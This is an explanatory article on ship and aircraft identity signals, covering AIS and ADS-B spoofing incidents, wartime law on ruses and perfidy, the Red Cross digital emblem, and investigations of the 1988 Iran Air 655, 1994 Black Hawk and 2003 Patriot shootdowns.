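Merchant ships broadcast their identities and positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and airliners do the same through a similar system called ADS-B. Neither system encrypts its messages or lets a receiver verify who sent them. A false position may come from a crew hiding its movements, an outsider inventing a track, or a transmitter working as intended whose satellite navigation receiver has picked up false signals.

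In June 2021, fake AIS tracks placed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live cameras showed both ships in port in Odesa. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference disrupted the reported positions of nearly a thousand ships a day in and around the Gulf. The tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June, two days after *Front Eagle*'s broadcasts had placed it on land in Iran. The United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, and the false position does not prove that interference caused it. When war with Iran resumed at the end of February 2026, interference affected more than a thousand ships, and some appeared to be at airports.

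Tracking data from August 2025 onward also showed a large Chinese military drone broadcasting the identities of other aircraft, including a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter, as it flew over the South China Sea. The broadcasts don't show why it used false identities, but the purpose may have been to test whether observers would notice.

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. Security researchers have since produced phantom aircraft in controlled tests with real transponders. Their results show that a deliberate attack is possible, but not that one took place in Washington.

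Radar, cameras and satellite images exposed several of these false positions because these sources did not depend on what the ship or aircraft reported. An air-defence crew can also check an identity signal against another sensor, if it has one and enough time.

### Ruses, perfidy and protected signals

The law of armed conflict permits much deception about identity. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. Standard examples of perfidy are pretending to surrender or to be a civilian.

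Whether a false identity signal is lawful depends on why it makes the defenders hold their fire. If a false IFF reply persuades them that an aircraft is one of their own, they spare it out of self-interest, because the law of armed conflict gives their own combat aircraft no protected status. An expert manual on air and missile warfare, published at Harvard in 2009, therefore counts false military codes as lawful ruses, provided that they do not imitate distress calls or protected signals. An attacking aircraft that broadcasts an airliner's identity, however, exploits the protection that the law gives civilians, and if it kills someone by this means, the attack is perfidy.

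Painted markings come under stricter rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids using enemy insignia during attacks or to shield or assist military operations, though it leaves the older rules on espionage in place. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, holds that the ban applies only during combat. The article on insignia does not mention electronic identification, so imitating an enemy's identity signal by radio may be lawful even when painting enemy insignia on a vehicle or aircraft is not.

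Medical signals have special legal protection. The Protocol's technical annex lets medical aircraft identify themselves with a flashing blue light, by radio or with an agreed transponder code. Improper use of these signals is unlawful even if nobody is hurt, and perfidious use that causes death or serious injury can be a war crime. Under the annex, the signals only help others recognise a protected craft and do not create its right to protection. A medical aircraft whose transponder fails keeps that right, though defenders are more likely to attack it by mistake.

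### The digital emblem

Someone attacking a hospital's computers from another country cannot see the red cross on its roof. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross began studying a "digital emblem", a machine-readable mark for the computers and networks of medical services and Red Cross organisations. It published its findings in 2022, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. One design, from researchers in Zurich, uses digital signatures and lets states and other authorities vouch for the organisation that displays the mark.

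As with IFF, an attacker who must reveal himself to check for an emblem will probably not check, so the designers had to make checking resemble ordinary internet traffic. Hospitals also need to be able to remove the emblem quickly, because in some conflicts it might attract attacks. The pilots who switched off their transponders had a similar fear.

A valid signature would show who had vouched for a computer, but not that its owner used it only for medical work. The emblem can restrain only attackers willing to respect it, and criminals could use it to find hospitals. A missing emblem would not make a computer a lawful target, since many protected organisations may never install one.

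## How were aircraft shot down in 1988 and 1994 although they were sending identity signals?

Identity signals can also fail without any deception. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was sending an ordinary civil code, and killed all 290 people aboard. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters whose transponders were sending military replies over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In both cases American equipment received signals from the aircraft, but the people who fired believed they were attacking an enemy.

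This section includes the 1988 attack on a neutral airliner, although it was not friendly fire, because the crew that fired had a correct identity signal on their consoles and still misidentified the aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. The *Vincennes* had the Aegis air-defence system, which could follow many aircraft at long range but could not tell an airliner from a fighter. On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the battle, Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas in Iran, bound for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the Bandar Abbas airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

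The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes, voice recordings and testimony. The ship's radar detected the airliner just after take-off, 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder replied in Mode 3 from then until the missiles struck. But standing orders required American ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew began by presuming that the aircraft was hostile.

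The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, attributes this partly to the dim lighting, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

The sailor also queried the aircraft from a separate IFF console, which accepted replies from one area at a time. That area did not move with the track he had selected. He had set the area on Bandar Abbas, and he kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds as it flew away from the airport. When a military Mode 2 reply appeared, he took it to be the airliner's. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s had been using, so he announced a possible F-14.

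Investigators concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals much farther than usual. Cox considers an F-14 the most likely source. The investigators could not confirm the source and thought an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport could also have sent the reply.

The ship's main combat system matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, and its tapes contain only Mode 3 replies from the airliner. The separate console did not always match them, so the operator had to judge which aircraft a reply came from. Other crew members heard his announcement, and one of them labelled the track as an F-14 on the large display. Some later remembered seeing the Mode 2 code on their own consoles, though the tapes do not support this. One officer told the captain, William Rogers, that it was possibly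 a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but the F-14 label stayed.

### What the tapes recorded and what the captain heard

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was still directing the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment around the control room. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited when it reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm an F-14. By the time he turned the firing key, the reports he was hearing differed sharply from the ship's data.

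| | Recorded data | Reports to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| **IFF reply** | Civil Mode 3 only | A military reply associated with Iranian F-14s |
| **Altitude in the last minute before firing** | Climbing from about 10,500 to 12,400 feet | Falling |
| **Speed in the same minute** | About 370 to 385 knots | Increasing |
| **Route** | Inside the civil airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Turning out of the airway to attack |

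The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 nautical miles from the ship. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. But the large display in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared on smaller screens. He relied on an air-defence adviser to interpret the situation, and the adviser passed on a petty officer's increasingly agitated reports without checking the altitude on his own screen.

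Navy medical specialists suggested that the false reports of a descent came from "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer, already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously made the evidence fit. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have misread his screen and confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, the airliner passed through that height about half a minute after the missiles hit it, so some witnesses may have mixed up what they saw before and after the hit.

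Rogers offered another explanation, involving track numbers. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while another American frigate, USS *Sides*, numbered it 4131. The ships' data network soon settled on 4131. The number 4474 then went to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. Cox presents it as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the tapes with the witnesses' recollections. It supports Rogers's account and gives less weight to stress than Fogarty did.

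The U.S. Department of Defense found no mix-up of track numbers on the network, in the sense that two aircraft had not shared the number 4131. Rogers's explanation requires only that somebody used the old number, 4474, and the investigation's timeline gives him some support. Between one and two minutes before he fired, an operator on the *Vincennes* selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track's speed was then 448 knots, which is close to the 445 to 450 knots that some of the crew remembered and well above the airliner's speed. But investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their own displays, so nobody can establish which track they looked up.

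### How USS *Sides* judged the same aircraft

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the airliner with its own radar. Its operators saw a Mode 3 reply and a steady climb. Two of them concluded that it was a regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, but he did not recall hearing them.

David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, decided that the aircraft was not a threat. In Cox's account, he thought it was an airliner because it was climbing, was giving off no F-14 radar signals and did not react when the *Sides* aimed its missile radar at it. A military pilot would probably have been warned of that radar, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect it. The investigation gives somewhat different reasons, saying Carlson noted that the aircraft's path would not bring it close to his ship, that an F-14 had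 limited ability to attack ships, and that similar flights had proved harmless. These reasons could have led him to hold fire even if he still thought the aircraft might be an F-14.

The *Sides* had a sounder assessment than the *Vincennes*, but Carlson did not share it with the *Vincennes* crew before they fired. According to Cox, he assumed that their ship's more advanced radar was giving Rogers a better picture than his own.

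### Did the false F-14 label cause the shootdown?

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and argued that the Mode 2 error was not critical. Without it, he reasoned, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it much like an F-14. An attacker could also send a civil code, or none at all, as Iranian fighters had done that April. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, gave the crew's mistakes more weight. He found that the Mode 2 report had convinced the air-defence team that it was tracking an F-14, and he thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

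Even if Crowe was right that a civil code proved little, the F-14 label probably made later mistakes harder to correct, because the crew could easily use it to explain ambiguous evidence. For example, Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off, so the lack of radar emissions was no longer strong evidence against an attack.

The airliner had few other ways to show that it was harmless. The *Vincennes* repeatedly sent radio warnings on military and civil distress frequencies, but did not make clear which aircraft it was warning. Investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. The ship's crew took the lack of a reply as further evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

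Fogarty found no culpable conduct by American personnel and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because, in his view, its gunboats had started the battle and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. Cox reports that some other naval officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency. Cox also reports that the Navy at first withheld the fact that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters.

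Fogarty recommended several changes:

- making the IFF console's listening area follow the selected track
- giving crews the option to show altitude on the large displays
- developing a common method for identifying aircraft in crowded airspace
- training crews against targets that fly like airliners.

Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies, and Crowe suggested showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations, as amended by reviewers, in August 1988. The changes to the console and displays addressed clear weaknesses, but the approval does not show that the Navy made them or that they worked.

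### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from a zone in northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. An AWACS, an aircraft carrying a large radar and a team of controllers, flew over Turkey and directed coalition flights. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the US Army's Black Hawk helicopters, which often flew to Zakhu, just inside the zone. But according to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, nobody told the fighter pilots about the exception. The daily flight order listed the helicopters "as required", without times.

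On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks stopped at Zakhu, told the AWACS crew they were leaving, and flew deeper into the zone. Two F-15s entered soon afterwards. At about the same time, the helicopters flew among mountains and their signals faded from the AWACS displays. The computer kept moving their tracks at the last known speed and direction but dropped the "H" that marked them as helicopters.

Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot found a low, slow aircraft on his radar. He queried its IFF, received no friendly reply in Mode 1 and reported the contact to the AWACS, where a controller said he had nothing at that location. After the pilot's second report, a controller said he had radar returns there but did not mention that they might be friendly. The two F-15s then flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye. The lead pilot mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters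 that Iraq used, and each F-15 fired one missile.

### Why the F-15s saw no friendly reply

Coalition aircraft were supposed to use one Mode 1 code inside the zone and another outside it, but the Black Hawks were still using the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this mismatch had prevented the F-15s from receiving a Mode 1 reply.

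GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which reviewed the investigation for Congress, rejects that conclusion. GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis of the lead pilot's testimony, which found that with the settings he described, some of his queries should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode 2 code. (Leveson and colleagues mistakenly apply this finding to Mode 4.) The code mismatch was real, but it cannot fully explain the missing reply if the pilot described his settings accurately. He may have misremembered the settings or missed a reply, or the equipment may have failed.

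The results of the encrypted Mode 4 queries are even harder to explain. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first Mode 4 query had produced a friendly reply. Nine days later he told the board that the indication had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a fault in the system. Later queries showed no reply. Tests found no fault in his interrogator. His wingman's equipment could not display Mode 4 replies from a test set, but later laboratory tests found no problem that would have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but it was too badly damaged for investigators to tell whether it had been working fully.

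The board president suggested that the helicopter crews might have loaded their Mode 4 codes incorrectly. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the evidence supported this. Neither the board nor GAO could determine why the F-15s had not received a steady Mode 4 reply.

### What the AWACS crew knew

The AWACS received the replies that the F-15 pilots did not see. Its recordings show intermittent Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies from the helicopters starting about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies became more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the helicopters and fighters appeared too close together on the displays for the crew to tell them apart.

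The crew also knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were heading east into the zone, but nobody warned the F-15 pilots. The helicopter crews could not warn them either, because they were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the F-15 pilots talking about them.

An officer on the AWACS represented the operation's air commanders and had authority to stop an attack. The F-15 pilots were supposed to report an unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. He knew about the interception and was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap. He later testified that he had not expected the pilots to fire so soon. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

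### Why looking at the helicopters did not help

Each F-15 made only one identification pass. The lead pilot said he saw the helicopters for three or four seconds, and the wingman said he saw them for two or three. The accident board found that the pilots had flown too fast, and at altitudes and distances from which they were unlikely to see the helicopters' markings.

The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look more like Hinds carrying weapons on their wings. The pilots had received little training in recognising Army helicopters. The Army had taken the training photographs from the ground, and none of those of Black Hawks showed the external tanks. The lead pilot also assumed that the helicopters were Iraqi because they were over Iraq, though he later acknowledged that Hinds could have been Syrian or Iranian.

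The leader asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "Tally two", which the leader took as agreement. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not identified them, and he did not tell the leader this before firing.

Unlike Rogers, the pilots were not under attack or short of time. The helicopters were flying away from the area reserved for the Kurds and posed no threat to the fighters. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone. The task force commander attributed the pilots' haste partly to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored another officer on the AWACS who ordered them to stop an interception.

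The *Vincennes* operator apparently attached a true signal to the wrong track. Over Iraq, the pilots misjudged true signals and real aircraft because they had the wrong expectations. They expected friendly aircraft to send the Mode 1 code used inside the zone, no friendly helicopters to be ahead of them, and Black Hawks to look like their training pictures. Several checks therefore seemed to confirm one another, although each relied on the pilots' incomplete information about their own side.

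### Local habits or inadequate control?

In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift". Planners write rules to coordinate separate groups, but in everyday work each group departs from those rules in ways that suit its own tasks. When nothing goes wrong, the departures become normal, yet each group still assumes that the others are following the original rules. The differences become dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on one another, as the helicopter crews, fighter pilots and AWACS controllers did that morning.

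Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and her co-authors ask why the organisation failed to enforce its safety requirements. One requirement was that pilots know which aircraft were in the zone and whether each belonged there. Leveson and her colleagues examine every level of authority, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for missing instructions, poor coordination, inadequate feedback and people acting on a false picture of the situation.

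The Mode 1 mismatch fits Snook's explanation well. The helicopter crews had stopped following a rule that required them to change codes, and the lapse had caused no obvious trouble. Leveson and colleagues would add that someone higher up should have noticed.

The radio problem fits their explanation better. The Black Hawk crews appeared to have neglected to change frequency when they entered the zone. But the operation's commander testified that his staff had described staying on the same frequency as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. F-15 pilots had orders to turn off the anti-jamming feature when talking to several other types of aircraft, but the list left out Black Hawks. The problem therefore lay partly in the rules, because even if the helicopter crews had changed frequency, they could not have talked to the fighters unless the F-15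 pilots had also changed their radio setting.

Warnings had also reached people who could have acted. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained about fighters repeatedly locking radar onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The Army did not install suitable radios until after the 1994 shootdown.

Both explanations have limits. Drift is common in organisations that never have a disaster, so Snook's theory does not easily predict which habits will prove dangerous. Leveson's approach gives investigators a more systematic way to look for weaknesses, but almost any accident can look like inadequate control in hindsight. Neither explanation removes individual responsibility. An Air Force task force of more than 120 people singled out the AWACS crew for not giving the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots for misidentifying the helicopters.

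As a precaution, Snook's account suggests regularly comparing what each unit does with what other units think it does. Leveson's account also supports changing faulty rules, incompatible equipment and reporting channels that do not produce a response.

### What changed after 1994

Within a day of the shootdown, commanders changed the rules of engagement, added helicopter flight times to the daily order and clarified the AWACS crew's duties. An Air Force team later made about 140 recommendations on AWACS control, ground command and visual identification. The Air Force changed its aircraft recognition training, the Black Hawks received new radios, and an F-15 pilot joined the task force's staff. GAO counted hundreds of corrective actions in all but did not evaluate whether they were appropriate.

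The military investigated 14 officers. It court-martialled only one, the AWACS officer who supervised the controllers, and the court acquitted him. The Air Force later barred both F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years.

Compatible radios and flight times on the daily order let pilots learn about friendly helicopters without relying on IFF. This mattered because investigators never found out why Mode 4 had failed, so they could not be sure that anyone had fixed the problem.

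## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003?

Mode 4 performed badly again during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and this time software classified each target first. On 22 March an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its two crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

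Each crew believed it was firing at an incoming missile. Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles during the war. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

### Tornado ZG710

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF inquiry that drew on the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base, shortly before 3 a.m. local time. It had just begun to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew's interrogator received no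 reply, and the crew fired.

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

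The lack of a reply was one of the criteria, so it had already counted against the Tornado by the time the symbol appeared. A crew that then took the missing reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the entire mission, although its transponder had seemed to be working. Ground crew checked its Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and it learned that some of these failures might produce no cockpit warning. The crew could use the procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure.

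Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, might have given the battery another way to identify ZG710, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. The codes would not have helped, however, if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, including Mode 1.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, rather than the usual sense in weapons debates of a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this isolation might have contributed to the missing Mode 1 codes. It also kept the crew from seeing the wider airspace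 picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applies Leveson's method to the accident and points out that the battery was left with a single source of identification, Mode 4, which then failed.

According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. Waiting would probably have helped, because the board expected that the system would have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false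 alarms.

Early reports suggested the airmen were at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation (Riggs, 2004), mentions published claims that the crew had not switched on their IFF. But the RAF board concluded that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, either deliberately or by accident. It also found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. Those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly.

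US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had mistaken for a missile. The difference in emphasis affects the remedy, because a more reliable transponder would have left the broad criteria and the weak rules in place for the next aircraft that failed to reply.

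### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked onto the jet. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the jet's anti-radiation missile damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt.

According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and the system had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, the battery's error led to the pilot's mistake, since a radar lock is normally good evidence that someone on the ground is about to fire. Navy pilots were also wary of the Patriots. In an email home shortly before his death, White wrote about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

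### A safeguard that triggered a launch

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry into the shootdowns, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the rest of the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

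On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

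Because the system was in automatic mode with a target already selected, the familiar order to make a launcher ready was the last human decision before launch. The person who gave it thought another decision would follow, as it would have in semi-automatic mode.

Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. They fired a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that uses its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by direct impact. In his account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found White's jet, which happened to be there.

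Central Command's published summary differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. One battery mistook one of them, flown by White, for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. The matching reports made all the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

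The accounts disagree about whether the crews were looking at White's jet or at a false track near it, and about whether anyone meant to order a launch. Hawley's own 2007 report stated that the system had misclassified the F/A-18. Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources, but their account fits Hawley's later version better. They described a missile track and a separate unknown target on the command centre's display, followed by an order to bring up the launchers that started an automatic launch. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary's finding that staff violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". This also fits Hawley's later version, but the page is a rewritten news story and therefore weak evidence. A firm answer may be impossible, because Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data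 recorders had been working.

The agreement between the two batteries may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT professor Theodore Postol suggests that batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals, producing false targets that the system then matched with real aircraft. This is an outside expert's conjecture, but if it is right, several batteries could have shown the same false missile because of the same interference, and each extra report would have raised the operators' confidence without giving them new evidence.

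### Why better IFF might not have saved White

None of these accounts reports a fault in White's transponder. Ballistic missiles don't carry transponders, so once the software had classified the track as a missile, the crew would have expected no reply. If the track was false, there was nothing at that position to reply. A correct reply from White's jet would have applied only to the jet's own track, and the false track would have looked just as dangerous.

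IFF could have helped more if the track was the jet, as Central Command concluded. But someone would still have had to query an object that the system had already classified as a missile, and then trust the reply over that classification.

Checking the target's speed might have been more useful. Riggs reports that the crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display changed the label for White's wingman from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire.

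### What the Army knew before the war

Riggs and his crew saw false missile tracks in Kuwait weeks before the invasion, and rules barred them from reporting the problem. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers later said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks on the equipment, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles.

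A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered similar problems. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, acknowledges that units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share what they knew about such problems. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had warned the aircrews either.

Some of the weaknesses were much older. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but software upgrades had not fully solved the problem and training did not mention it. Crews still believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region, and Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky after 12 years of concentrating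 on ballistic missiles.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Pentagon asked a new task force to study Patriot's performance in the war. In its public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005) warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, but it identified three shortfalls.

The first was Mode 4, which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already shown this, and the task force was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem permanently. This finding applies directly to the Tornado, but much less clearly to the F/A-18.

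The second problem was poor information sharing. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis lacked the links and methods needed to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, although commanders tended to assume that they did so. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

The third concerned the way Patriot operated. Its largely automatic procedures and its operators' trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack. But in the 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, there were potentially millions of occasions on which a unit could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

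The task force called the missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight confirmed interceptions and one probable one, considering only ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims all nine as interceptions. The Arms Control Association, citing the Army's own history, notes that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in all. Of those that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, but the Army gave no official explanation for another nine.

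Hawley's 2007 report puts friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements. American Patriot units engaged eleven targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The 18 percent is the share of engagements that involved friendly aircraft, not the chance that a friendly aircraft flying past a battery would be attacked. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights probably never came near a battery. With only eleven engagements, one fewer mistake would have lowered the friendly fire share to 10 percent.

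### Was the tactical director at fault?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It held that he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement but failed to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged them to believe the system was reliable.

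Trained officers at the battery that spared White's wingman questioned a missile symbol despite having orders to launch, which gives the Army board some support. But those officers had more time. The director had not decided to fire, so he could stop the engagement only after realising that his order had started one. Hawley has some stake in blaming the institution, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992 and the accidents supported his warnings. But the Army board also blamed the institution, criticising training based on "rote drills" and judging Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

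The Army may not have reprimanded anyone. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Remedies

The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, first responded to White's death by withdrawing their authority to decide when to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

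Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* reports that commanders also barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. With the second order, commanders accepted a higher risk of spoofing to reduce false rejections.

The RAF's recommendations dealt with the IFF fault that the Tornado's crew could not see. The head of Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said this work was under way.

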